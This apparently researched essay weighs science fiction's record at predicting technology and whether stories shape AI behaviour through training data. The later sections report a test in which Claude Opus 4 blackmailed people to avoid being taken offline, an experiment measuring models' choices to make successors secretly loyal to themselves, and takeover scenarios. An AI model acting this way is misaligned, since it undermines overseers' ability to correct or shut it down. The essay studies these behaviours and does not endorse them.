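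That 52 per cent is a share of the 3,078 verdicts that 34 volunteers gave on 105 statements in the second project. About 12 per cent of the verdicts were "true", but when the software engineer averaged the verdicts on each statement, only three statements came out closest to "true". Averaging is strict, because a statement that eight people in ten call true still misses the top grade if the other two call it weakly false. Both figures are much lower than the 86 per cent that Kurzweil's admirers quote. The engineer checked the list behind that claim and counted four correct predictions out of 59.

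In *The Year 2000* (1967), one of the most famous works of professional forecasting, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate the forecasts, and the panel judged about 45 per cent of them accurate. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

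Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concluded that Kahn and Wiener had been hugely overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates in their list of 100 innovations. Muehlhauser considered a milder reading but rejected it because they followed the list with 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. Those odds imply a chance of up to 83 per cent, so they must have thought the first 100 were likelier still. Their book drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, yet its hit rate was about the same as Asimov's. The predictions were different, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the similarity is a reason to doubt that extra effort alone makes long-range forecasts better.

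The Bryce study for Open Philanthropy, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, was broader. Mullins (2018) extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents by bodies such as NASA and the United Nations, and was able to check 435 of them. A forecast succeeded if the event happened close enough to the predicted date, usually within 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000, for example, succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. By this standard, 152 forecasts succeeded, or 35 per cent. Forecasters who extrapolated numerical trends were right 48 per cent of the time, and those who polled experts only 16 per cent. Forecasts more than 20 years ahead did about as well as forecasts for ten years.

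On technology, 47 of the 128 forecasts succeeded (37 per cent). The three science-fiction writers together got 110 of 216 technology predictions right (51 per cent). This doesn't show that they were better than NASA, because the Bryce study counted forecasts as failures if they came true at the wrong time, while Arb often had no date to check. Even for one book, the success rate depends on the test. Kahn and Wiener succeeded on 12 of the 32 forecasts that Mullins checked (37.5 per cent). Still, these figures give no reason to think that science-fiction writers forecast technology worse than professionals when they write nonfiction.

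### Why 45 per cent is hard to interpret

The critic Gary Westfahl recalled in the science-fiction magazine Locus (2009) that Jack Smith, a *Los Angeles Times* columnist, collected the tabloids' predictions each year and predicted the opposite. Smith said that Princess Diana would not enter a nunnery and that Frank Sinatra would not run for president. He was always right, but that doesn't make him a better forecaster than Asimov, because his predictions were so easy.

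A hit rate therefore needs a baseline. Suppose two writers each make 100 predictions and get 45 right. Well-informed people at the time would have given each of the first writer's predictions a 45 per cent chance, so they would have learned nothing from him. They would have given each of the second writer's predictions only a 5 per cent chance, so the second writer knew something they didn't. To tell which of the two Asimov resembles, researchers would need to know what informed people in 1964 thought of his predictions, and nobody asked them. Arb's difficulty grades are a substitute, but people assigned them up to seventy years after the predictions.

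A coin flip is the wrong comparison for most of these predictions, though Karnofsky wondered whether getting half right was any better than writing down things that might happen and flipping a coin on each. A random guesser has an even chance on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a president will still be in office next year, but not on an open statement about the year 2014, which can be wrong in far more ways than it can be right. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, explains that the psychologist Philip Tetlock could compare experts with random guessing because he gave them fixed sets of answers. Past long-range forecasts rarely allow this comparison. Muehlhauser was also unconvinced by the model of guessing behind Mullins's report that every forecasting method beat an uninformed guess.

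A forecaster's confidence matters as well. If half of someone's predictions come true, a 50 per cent chance for each was well judged and 90 per cent was overconfident. The three writers mostly gave no probabilities, so scorers can't tell how well they judged their uncertainty. Karnofsky thinks well-judged confidence matters less than whether people can make interesting predictions that often come true. He has a point, because an overconfident forecaster may still be worth hearing, and listeners can correct for the overconfidence.

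An overall rate also hides large differences between subjects. Albright found that about 80 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with 45 per cent of their forecasts overall. A reader who relied on the overall rate would have been too sceptical of their claims about computers and too trusting of those about hibernation. Even the 80 per cent rate may not apply to advanced AI, since predicting that businesses would use computers everywhere is very different from predicting what a machine more capable than people would do.

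### Lists of successes

Articles about science fiction's foresight usually list successful predictions without giving the total number of predictions made. They credit submarines, Moon landings and video calls to the authors who first imagined them. One such article, in Big Issue, describes authors' "uncanny ability" to glimpse the future. One of its examples is Clarke's suggestion that surgeons in Edinburgh might one day operate on distant patients, which he made in a 1964 television interview, not in a story. The article also includes a failed prediction from Asimov, whose story "Everest" predicted that nobody would climb the mountain but came out seven months after Hillary and Tenzing had reached the top.

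Westfahl attributed the successes to the law of averages. Science-fiction writers make thousands upon thousands of predictions, so some are bound to come true, and psychics stay in business for the same reason. A list of 100 successes could come from 10,000 predictions of which 1 per cent came true, or from 200 of which half did, and a reader who sees only the list can't tell which.

Writers of such lists also choose what counts as a match after they know what happened. This choice affects how the French pictures of the year 2000 that Liu discussed are scored. One of Karnofsky's readers called most of them comically bad, while another said that more than half were accurate if judged by what the machines did and not by how they looked. A floor-cleaning device succeeds by the second standard but may fail by the first. Sometimes the story also helped cause the match, as may have happened with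 stories about atomic weapons, and counting it as a forecast then credits the author with predicting something the story influenced.

### How stories tend to be wrong

Westfahl thought science fiction's failed predictions might be more useful than its successful ones. He searched old stories for the mistaken assumptions behind their predictions and found seven.

Three mistakes in science-fiction forecasts concern how people take up new technology. Writers assume that everyone in the future will be rich enough to buy whatever engineers can make, such as domes over cities and moving pavements. They also assume that a new method will drive out the old one. In Hugo Gernsback's *Ralph 124C 41+*, a machine that records thoughts has entirely replaced the pen, even though Ralph has just signed an autograph. Finally, they assume that people will use any device that works, which is why so many imagined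 futures include jet packs.

Writers also assume that trends will continue indefinitely. Orwell saw totalitarian governments spreading in the 1940s and imagined that they would cover the world by 1984. Other writers expect a new technology to work like an old one. In *The Jetsons*, for example, people commute by air along marked highways with traffic police. Westfahl thought writers made the same mistake about space travel. Aviation went from the Wright brothers to regular commercial flights in about forty years, and writers expected spaceflight to develop as quickly.

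The last two assumptions help the plot. In many stories, people blunder into disasters that a little forethought would have prevented. In Frederik Pohl's "The Midas Plague", factories make far too much, so citizens spend their days wearing out clothes and eating food they don't want, until someone thinks of having robots consume the goods instead. Westfahl called the other assumption the Fallacy of Drama, the belief that great changes come quickly, from a single event or person. His counterexample is the acceptance of unmarried couples living together in the United States, which spread between the 1950s and the 1970s without any one leader.

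These questions are useful to ask about a story, but they are less reliable for rejecting predictions, which is how Westfahl used them. He started from failures, so he couldn't see how often successful predictions had the same features. A writer who had extended the trend towards smaller and cheaper computers would have been right despite committing the Fallacy of Extrapolation. Westfahl's own judgements show the danger. He thought solar power made much more sense in small units on homes than in huge plants, but companies have since built many huge plants. He also predicted that schools in western countries would go back to the slide rule.

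Forecasts in fiction can also be wrong in the opposite direction. One reader of Karnofsky's post noted that a 1961 story by Clarke has hypersonic airliners in the 1970s, while in *Childhood's End* a twenty-first-century character has to search a specialised library to identify a star. Clarke overestimated progress in aircraft and underestimated progress in computers. Two stories by one author are far too few to show that this pattern is common, but if it were, readers should trust old stories less about rockets and expect their forecasts about machines that process information to be too modest.

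### A fair test of fiction

To find out how often science fiction is right, researchers would first need a sample of stories chosen without regard to whether their predictions came true. They could, for example, take every tenth story from the science-fiction magazines of 1950 to 1965. They would then list the claims in each story before checking any of them, and keep only those whose dates have passed, because a claim about the year 3000 can't be checked yet.

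Anyone scoring these forecasts would also have to decide what counts as one claim. If a story assumes cheap atomic power and mentions atomic cars, atomic ovens and atomic lamps, it has made one guess, not three. It would make sense to score the setting separately from the plot, because the plot may depend more on what the story needs.

The results would then need to be compared with nonfiction forecasts from the same years, on the same subjects and over the same time spans. Asimov and Clarke would be especially useful because they wrote both kinds. If the forecasts in Clarke's stories were much less accurate than those in his essays on the same technology, the demands of storytelling would probably explain the difference, since the author's knowledge was the same. Comparing Clarke's stories with a NASA report couldn't separate the effect of storytelling from differences in knowledge.

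Even a good hit rate for stories would not be enough to calculate a likelihood ratio for resemblance to fiction. Researchers would also need to list developments that did happen, chosen without regard to fiction, and count how many had appeared in stories beforehand.

None of the studies described here did this. One obstacle was time, since Arb's project took its three authors about eight person-weeks, including five to collect the texts. AI models could now do much of the reading. But Spicer tested them on an article in which Asimov stated his expectations fairly plainly, and was unsure whether they would do as well with implicit predictions, like most of those in novels.

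## Cases in which fiction influenced what was built

A story can match a later event even if its author foresaw nothing. Apart from luck, a match has three possible explanations. The author may have reasoned well about where the facts of the day would lead. The author and the people who built what the story describes may have learned from the same scientists. Or the story may have helped cause the event, because someone able to bring it about had read it.

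A novel's resemblance to a later invention shows foresight only if the novelist reasoned well. When the novel influenced the inventor, the resemblance is mainly evidence that the inventor read it. If the novelist and the inventor relied on the same science, that science is a better guide to what is coming than the novel.

A story can match a later development for more than one reason. In *Prescience, Prediction, Extrapolation and Inspiration* (2026), the astronomer Elizabeth Stanway discusses "The Land Ironclads", a 1903 story by H. G. Wells about armoured fighting vehicles. Wells extrapolated from machines that already existed or were being developed. Winston Churchill later said the story had given him the confidence to support the first tanks, so Wells's prediction came true partly because Churchill had read it.

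### Wells and Soddy's physics

The most famous match is between the atomic bomb and Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), published 31 years before Hiroshima. In the novel, a chemist named Holsten makes a speck of bismuth disintegrate violently in 1933, and atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities in a war in 1956.

Wells dedicated the novel to *The Interpretation of Radium*, by the chemist Frederick Soddy, and acknowledged that long passages came from its eleventh chapter. *The Origins of British Nuclear Culture* (Willis, 1995) quotes a letter in which Wells told a friend, "My idea is taken from Soddy." He explained that people would learn to break down heavy atoms, just as they had once learned to burn coal. A reviewer noticed the borrowing in a May 1914 review that Scientific American has republished online.

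Soddy had thought of the weapon too. He told the Royal Engineers in a lecture that anyone able to release the energy in heavy matter could destroy the earth. The physicist Ernest Rutherford had remarked that some fool in a laboratory might blow up the universe unawares. The novelist Robert Cromie had also used the idea before Wells, describing a plot to "undo creation" with an atomic device in 1895.

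Admirers of the novel's foresight often note that Wells dated Holsten's discovery to 1933, a year before Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie discovered how to make ordinary elements radioactive. But Wells was choosing dates to suit his plot. In a 1921 preface, he explained that he had set the war as late as 1956 partly to give his chemist time to make progress. He added that 1956, "or for that matter 2056", might not be too late for the release of atomic energy. He also wrote that the story's misses far outnumbered its hits.

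Popular accounts tend to describe the bomb in Wells's novel as more modern than it is. A blog post, *The Influence of Science Fiction on Science*, credits him with a bomb based on a nuclear chain reaction. Wells did imagine a process that would keep going once started, but a nuclear chain reaction depends on neutrons, which nobody discovered until 1932. His bombs also go on exploding long after they land, which is why he called them a "continuing explosive", whereas a real atomic bomb releases nearly all its explosive energy in an instant.

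Wells's own reasoning was mostly about politics. He argued that science had made separate sovereign states impossible, and that trying to keep them might destroy humanity. States did acquire weapons that could destroy cities, and the danger he described is real. But he was wrong that separate states could not continue alongside it, since they are still sovereign more than eighty years later.

### Rutherford and Szilard

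In September 1933 Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. Many people quote this as a great expert's mistake about something a novelist had got right. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) defends him because he was discussing reactions set off by a beam of protons from a new accelerator. Such a beam uses far more energy than the few atoms it hits can release.

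A newspaper report in *Ernest Rutherford*, a collection of his sayings, supports this defence. In the report, he rules out practical energy "in this way" and adds that there was no sign of a practical use yet. But his 1939 biography gives a broader statement, that physicists were unlikely ever to control atomic energy on a commercially valuable scale. Backreaction's defence therefore covers only part of what he apparently said. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he also feared that people might release the energy before they had learned to live in peace, so he was not dismissing the energy itself as a fantasy.

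The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had fled Germany that spring, was in London when he read about the speech. He had read Wells's novel in Berlin the year before. Decades later he recalled that the book had impressed him greatly, but he had taken it purely as fiction and had not wondered whether such things could happen. Rutherford's remark did make him wonder, and as he crossed a street he saw how it might be done.

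Szilard imagined an element whose atoms split when a neutron hits them and release two neutrons each. Those two neutrons would split two more atoms, releasing four neutrons, and so on. After 80 doublings, a single round would split more than 10^24 atoms, about as many as there are in half a kilogram of uranium. If the lump of the element was large enough, the reaction would spread by itself, without a beam like Rutherford's.

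By his own account, Szilard got the idea while thinking about an expert's denial, not while reading Wells's novel. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Leó Szilárd*, however, Wells's bombs inspired him to become the first scientist to seriously examine how to make nuclear weapons. Stanway also writes that Szilard took up Wells's idea as a possibility worth investigating, although she says she had not found the original source of Szilard's remarks.

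The novel did affect what Szilard did next. In 1934 he applied for a patent that set out the laws of a chain reaction, and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He said he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells. In the novel, Holsten has a similar worry on the evening after his discovery, and vaguely feels that a secret association of wise men should look after it until the world is ready. Szilard didn't say he was copying Holsten, but in 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only among themselves.

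Reading Wells did not convince Szilard that a chain reaction would work. For a while he suspected that beryllium could sustain one, because the published mass for helium was wrong, and later he tested indium. In December 1938 he gave up and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later, six years after he read Wells, he heard that the chemist Otto Hahn had split uranium. In his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that everything Wells had predicted then "appeared suddenly real to me".

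Other physicists were pursuing similar ideas. Enrico Fermi independently had the idea of a chain reaction in uranium, and in March 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group published evidence that splitting uranium releases neutrons. The discovery of the chain reaction would therefore probably not have come much later if Wells had never written the novel.

Wells more plausibly influenced Szilard's efforts to keep the research secret. According to Szilard, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 per cent and wanted to play it down. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard wanted to assume that a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. He tried to delay publication, but the head of the physics department at Columbia University decided against him. In the summer he drafted the warning letter to President Roosevelt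 that Albert Einstein signed. Wells may have made Szilard quicker to see the danger, but Szilard also expected a war with Germany, which would have worried him even if he had never read the novel.

### "Deadline" and the security inquiry

Cleve Cartmill's story "Deadline" can't have helped to cause the atomic bomb, because the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the bomb, was well under way when the story appeared in the March 1944 issue of *Astounding Science-Fiction*. In the story, an agent of the "Seilla" ("Allies" spelled backwards) goes behind the lines of the "Sixa" ("Axis" spelled backwards) to destroy their atomic bomb and spends many pages explaining how it works.

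On 8 March a counter-intelligence agent arrived unannounced at the office of John W. Campbell, the magazine's editor. Another agent noted the return addresses on Cartmill's post and got his postman to question him about the story. Cartmill at first boasted that he had relied on his own general knowledge, but later handed over Campbell's letters, which contained most of the technical explanations. *Beyond “Deadline”* (New York Review of Science Fiction, 2017) gives the fullest account of the inquiry.

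The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Cartmill, Cleve* says science-fiction fans were proud of "Deadline" and treated it as prime evidence that the genre could predict the future. But the idea of an atomic bomb was no secret. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *Death dust, 1941* (2014) that people had talked publicly about chain reactions since 1939, and that atomic bombs soon became common in science journalism and science fiction. "Deadline" was right that engineers could make a bomb from uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, but Wellerstein finds little truth in the story's specifics. In his first letter about the story, Campbell suggested that such a bomb might blow a piece of a continent off the planet.

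The encyclopedia also says that Cartmill used only material from public libraries, which may not be quite true. A commenter on Wellerstein's post quotes a January 1940 letter in which Campbell described spending half a day with nuclear researchers at Columbia, where Fermi and Szilard had done their experiments the year before. If the letter is accurate, the story and the bomb both drew partly on work at the same laboratory.

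The censors were trying to keep a subject out of print and didn't select stories for their accuracy, so the inquiry isn't proof that Cartmill had come close to the truth, although people often take it that way. A security officer at Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project purified uranium, accepted that the information might be public but objected to having so much of it in one place. In April 1945 the censors also asked the publishers of the Superman newspaper strip to stop mentioning atomic energy. Superman had just survived a cyclotron, a machine for smashing atoms, in a plot that had nothing to do with bombs.

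Magazine writers were much worse at predicting who would do the work. Berger (1979), in *Nuclear Energy*, shows that their stories usually had ingenious inventors and independent engineers develop atomic power, and that they did not foresee the huge government laboratories that built the bomb. He also quotes the physicist W. Bradford Shank, who wrote in 1946 that such writers deserved credit for persuading Americans that scientists could do almost anything, but not for guiding research.

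### Stories in the training data

Wells could influence the development of weapons only through readers such as Szilard and Churchill. Stories about AI can also affect AI systems directly, because developers train language models on those stories. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next words in an enormous collection of human writing, which includes stories about rebellious machines. Developers then train it further, in post-training, to be helpful and safe. When the model plays the part of an AI assistant, it may still draw on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave.

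Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, worried in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025) that text about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might teach models to behave the same way. The text could be fiction, or a blog post predicting that powerful models will have bad goals. He asked researchers to measure the effect in existing models and then compare remedies on a small scale before a large company tried them. He told Transformer that the effect was still "pretty hypothetical" (*Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*).

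The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario in which AI goes badly wrong, and some readers complained that it might cause the misalignment it warned about. The group replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that thousands of stories about good AIs and thousands about bad ones already exist, as well as millions about good and bad people, so one more would make almost no difference. It added that companies could remove such texts from the training data if experiments later showed a real problem. These are good reasons not to censor a new scenario, but the thousands of existing stories could still have a large combined effect.

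### An experiment with four models

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test by training four language models that differed mainly in what their training data contained about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI from the text, along with hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus extra documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

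The researchers then gave each model 4,174 situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one situation, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the current AI's own goals. For 2,671 of the situations, the researchers had generated thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations. They generated none for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would spread. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

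| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Training on documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, which extended to questions without matching documents. Training on more documents about badly behaved AIs raised the rate of misaligned choices only from 45 to 51 per cent on the matching questions, and not at all on the others. Both figures are close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm.

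Tice and colleagues also tested the models after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time on the matching questions, compared with 9 per cent for the model that had read about well-behaved AIs. Surprisingly, the model that had read extra documents about bad AIs now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make it easier to remove in later training. But when they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, the harm could last through post-training.

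The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect comes from fiction, because the filter removed news and research about AI as well as stories, and the extra documents ranged from research papers to film summaries. The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters each, and they chose between two written answers instead of carrying out a task. The researchers could afford to train each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between training runs. They also didn't use reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, although leading companies now use it widely.

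### Anthropic's explanation of blackmail

In a test scenario in 2025, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to avoid being taken offline. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic now thinks the main cause was internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Its researchers wrote that the model had "most likely" learned such behaviour from science-fiction stories.

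Anthropic knows far more about its training data than outsiders do, but "most likely" is still a judgement about the cause. The headline is also narrower than the company's explanation, because internet text that portrays AI as evil includes researchers' warnings as well as novels and films.

### If the effect is real

If models learn behaviour from fiction, a story could be informative about AI behaviour even if its author foresaw nothing. Suppose a screenwriter who knows nothing about AI needs a villain and invents a machine that lies to avoid being switched off. Other writers copy the idea, developers train a model on their stories, and the model tells similar lies in a test. Anyone trying to predict the model's behaviour would have learned something from the film.

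Such a prediction would depend on decisions that developers can change. Tice and colleagues greatly reduced the misaligned choices by adding documents that made up about 1 per cent of the training text. A story might therefore describe one company's models accurately but not another's.

The effect would also be on how a model acts, not on how fast AI progresses. A model may imitate a fictional machine's lies, but it can't become highly intelligent just by reading about a machine that did so overnight. Even if every model behaved like Skynet when its operators tried to switch it off, this would not be evidence that AI progress is sudden rather than gradual.

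### Goals and rewards

A rival explanation for why models resist being switched off is that training rewards them for reaching goals. Being switched off would interfere with almost any goal, so a model could learn to resist it without ever reading about a robot uprising.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by training some models with stories about AI and others without them, and varying the amount of reward training within each group. If the stories are the main cause, models trained without them should rarely resist being switched off. If the rewards are the main cause, those models should resist too, and more often after more reward training.

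The experiment by Tice and colleagues covers only half of this comparison, because it did not use reinforcement learning and so could not show what rewards would add. Their model trained on filtered text still chose the misaligned action in 31 and 22 per cent of cases, so writing about AI can't easily account for all of the behaviour. But those choices could also come from texts the filter missed, a small model's mistakes, or stories in which human characters lie and cling to power. Text and rewards may also work together, if a model gets the idea of blackmail from its training text and learns from rewards to use whatever works.

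The credit science-fiction writers deserve for predicting that AI models would resist being switched off depends on why the models resist. If they resist because they were trained on stories about machines that did, the writers helped cause what they described. If they resist because it helps them reach their goals, a writer who worked this out in advance showed foresight, unless the writer got the idea from someone like Turing or Good.

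## Turning points in stories and in AI forecasts

Adventure films usually have a turning point that changes everything after it. Forecasts of sudden AI progress also have one, the moment when a single system leaves all the others behind, but forecasts of gradual progress need not. People who distrust forecasts that resemble film plots will therefore lean towards gradual progress before they have looked at any evidence about AI.

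### One moment, one machine, one genius

In August 2024 the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued for this distrust in *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, published in Understanding AI. Self-driving cars and talking computers were science fiction a generation ago, and Lee expects the future to resemble science fiction even more, so he does not dismiss an AI takeover for being science fiction. He objects that forecasts of doom are simpler than real history in the same ways that films are. A film has fewer characters, and the fate of the world may depend on a few decisions by one of them.

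His main example is *The Imitation Game*, a film about Alan Turing's work on German codes in the Second World War. At its climax, Turing realises in a bar that the Germans may use the same phrases, such as "weather report", in many messages. He races back to his code-breaking machine, the bombe, and breaks the code in under three minutes. In reality, cryptographers already knew that predictable phrases help to break codes, and Turing and his colleagues spent months gradually cutting the time that code-breaking took. The film also shows about six mathematicians designing, building and running the bombe by themselves, but thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, the code-breaking centre. Hundreds more built the machines in several factories, and by the end of the war hundreds of women were operating dozens of bombes.

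Lee sees similar simplifications in forecasts about AI, above all in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom described a "seed AI" that improves itself repeatedly, as in Good's intelligence explosion, and might reach superintelligence within days or even minutes. He expected the first such system to become a "singleton", a single entity in control of the world. Other people argue that nobody could check a superintelligent machine's advice, because its reasons would be too sophisticated. Lee compares such a machine to the misunderstood genius of the films. The real Turing, however, explained the bombe to his superiors, taught his methods to other mathematicians and made the machine simple enough for hundreds of people to learn.

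A likeness to films would not show that Bostrom was wrong, but Lee also looked at how Meta builds AI. In the company's paper on its language model Llama 3.1, he counted more than 30 places where Meta had used earlier Llama models to filter or write training data. Meta was already using AI to help build new models, and no single moment had marked the start. The human workforce had grown too, from about 170 people credited for Llama 2 to 736 for Llama 3.1. Lee expected AI to write perhaps 80 to 95 per cent of the code for new models within a few years. He did not expect a sudden jump in productivity if it took over the rest, because it would already be doing most of the work.

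The last few per cent of the work may matter more than he allows. One of his readers replied that self-improvement becomes the dominant force only when AI has replaced the last few people in the process. Suppose a project takes 100 days of human work and AI does its share instantly. The project takes 20 days if AI does 80 per cent of the work, five days if it does 95 per cent, and one day if it does 99 per cent. Going from 95 to 99 per cent therefore makes the project five times faster.

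This calculation leaves out work that takes time however clever the workers are, such as running experiments and building data centres. It also assumes AI can do the last part at all. Another reader compared the problem to self-driving cars, where engineers found the hardest cases in the last fifth. Whether progress speeds up or stalls near the end depends on what work remains, and films provide no information about that.

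### Two scenarios from 2025

Two scenarios from 2025 seem to fit Lee's contrast between real history and film. One is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the AI Futures Project scenario that some readers feared might itself teach AI to misbehave. The other is the Sable story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *AI 2027* reads more like a history than the Sable story does.

*AI 2027* opens in mid-2025 with AI assistants that can order a burrito but often bungle their tasks. A fictional company, OpenBrain, then builds a series of models that help to produce their successors. In early 2026, Agent-1 lets the company improve its algorithms 50 per cent faster than its staff could alone. Agent-2 raises the rate to three times that of the staff alone in January 2027, and Agent-3 raises it to four times in March. By then, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 can do as much coding as 50,000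 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. The overall rate rises less than this because coding is not the only thing that limits research.

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything during 2027. AI 2027 says this stage could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, so it might take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. The progress is gradual but very fast. It might still look sudden to someone who saw only the products on sale, because OpenBrain at first keeps intermediate systems such as Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself.

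Sable has no such series of predecessors in the story. Its maker, Galvanic, trains it with a new method, and nobody knows beforehand what it will be able to do. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes on a video version, quotes the book's description. Sable has a "parallel scaling law", meaning that it performs better the more machines it runs on. The turning point is a single long run in which Sable thinks for sixteen hours across 200,000 chips, more like 200,000 brains sharing their memories than 200,000 people talking. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that a person would need fourteen thousand years to think that many words.

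The *AI 2027* team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They held about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and took comments from more than 100 readers. They called the result their best guess, but only one of many possible futures. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, used their story to illustrate an argument from earlier chapters of their book.

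### Alexander's review

Scott Alexander compared the scenarios in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, published shortly before the book came out. He was not a neutral judge, because he had worked on *AI 2027*. He explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he had volunteered part-time since the previous October. He had rewritten the drafts to make them engaging, and his co-authors credited him with the fun parts.

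Alexander accepts that any story about superintelligence will sound like science fiction. He thinks authors should aim for the kind in which everything seems normal once the reader accepts the technology, as in *The Martian*, and avoid anything like *Star Wars*. He finds the Sable story "unnecessarily dramatic" because each of its many wild twists gives readers another chance to decide that the whole thing is crazy. He praises *AI 2027* for being boring by comparison.

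Alexander's more important objection is to the parallel scaling technique. He doubts that anything like it exists, though he says he is no expert and does not find it especially implausible. Without the technique, he would expect many competing AIs to improve over several years, rather than one AI suddenly going from safe to dangerous. The story therefore uses an invention that nobody has defended to settle the main disagreement between Yudkowsky and Soares and more moderate researchers. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky and Soares should either argue for the technique at length or leave it out.

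Something similar, at least in name, existed by then. *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models* (May 2025) describes running several streams of computation through a model at once and combining the results. The researchers found that this improves a model in much the same way as making it larger. But the benefit depends on how much the streams' mistakes differ, and the models were trained on only 42 billion tokens, or fragments of text. The paper makes the general idea more credible, but it gives no reason to expect one AI to leap far ahead of all the others, which is the part Alexander wanted justified.

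*AI 2027* has more drama than he suggests. Spies steal a model, an employee leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee's vote on whether to slow down determines which of the two endings follows. The scenario also relies on new techniques. Agent-3 comes from two breakthroughs in March 2027, one of which lets it reason in long lists of numbers instead of words, as Sable does.

*AI 2027* supports its breakthrough with evidence and argument. It cites a 2024 paper in which Meta researchers tried the idea, explains why companies had probably not adopted it, and says what would have to change before it became worthwhile. It also acknowledges that AI might still be reasoning in readable English by then, in which case the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". Readers can check these claims one at a time, which is a better reason to prefer the scenario than its being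 boring.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect abrupt change

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares defend the idea of abrupt change by arguing that a smooth increase in one thing can cause an abrupt change in another. Suppose a lump of uranium starts with 1,000 neutrons, and each produces an average of 0.98 new ones. After 100 rounds about 130 are left, and the reaction is dying out. If each produces 1.02 instead, there are more than 7,000 after 100 rounds and nearly 20 million after 500. Adding a little uranium can raise the average from 0.98 to 1.02 without any other change to the process.

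They think intelligence may have such a threshold because a human brain is built much like a chimpanzee's and is only three or four times as large. Our ancestors' brains grew in small steps, yet humans can now do things far beyond chimpanzees' abilities, such as travel to the Moon. AI might pass a similar threshold when it gains better long-term memory, can keep learning, or can build AI better than itself.

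Nobody knows where these thresholds are, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. They also concede that whatever set humans apart, such as language, may not do the same for AI, which has learned from human writing from the start. Their argument gives reason to take an abrupt change seriously, but it doesn't show that one is near. It is still much better than the Sable story, because it doesn't depend on an invented technique. It also explains how AI's measured ability could improve smoothly while its effects on the world changed abruptly.

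*Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* gives two reasons for using a single AI. The first is that it is realistic, since AlphaGo, the first program to beat a human champion at the board game Go, had no equal when it appeared, and neither did ChatGPT. The second is that the story was easier to write. Many AIs would have required distracting details about factions and their politics, and according to the paper, a group of AIs could carry out a plan against humanity just as well as one.

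Their wish to seem plausible also made the story slower, whereas Lee would expect it to make the story faster. *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* explains that they could have let Sable become superintelligent almost at once, which they considered entirely possible, but readers would have found a faster story harder to believe. They point out that most people first heard of the atomic bomb on the morning after it had destroyed a city. The bomb also shows a limit to Lee's argument from Bletchley Park. Huge government laboratories built it, as he would predict, but the large workforce did not make its arrival gradual for anyone outside.

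The book presents the story as only an example. Yudkowsky and Soares say they could have written about thousands of superhuman machines, because "there are many different ways the future could go" (quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED* by Max Harms, who works on AI alignment). But they add that all these ways lead to the same place, so their caveat covers the route and the number of machines, but not the ending.

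### Looking for the unsupported step

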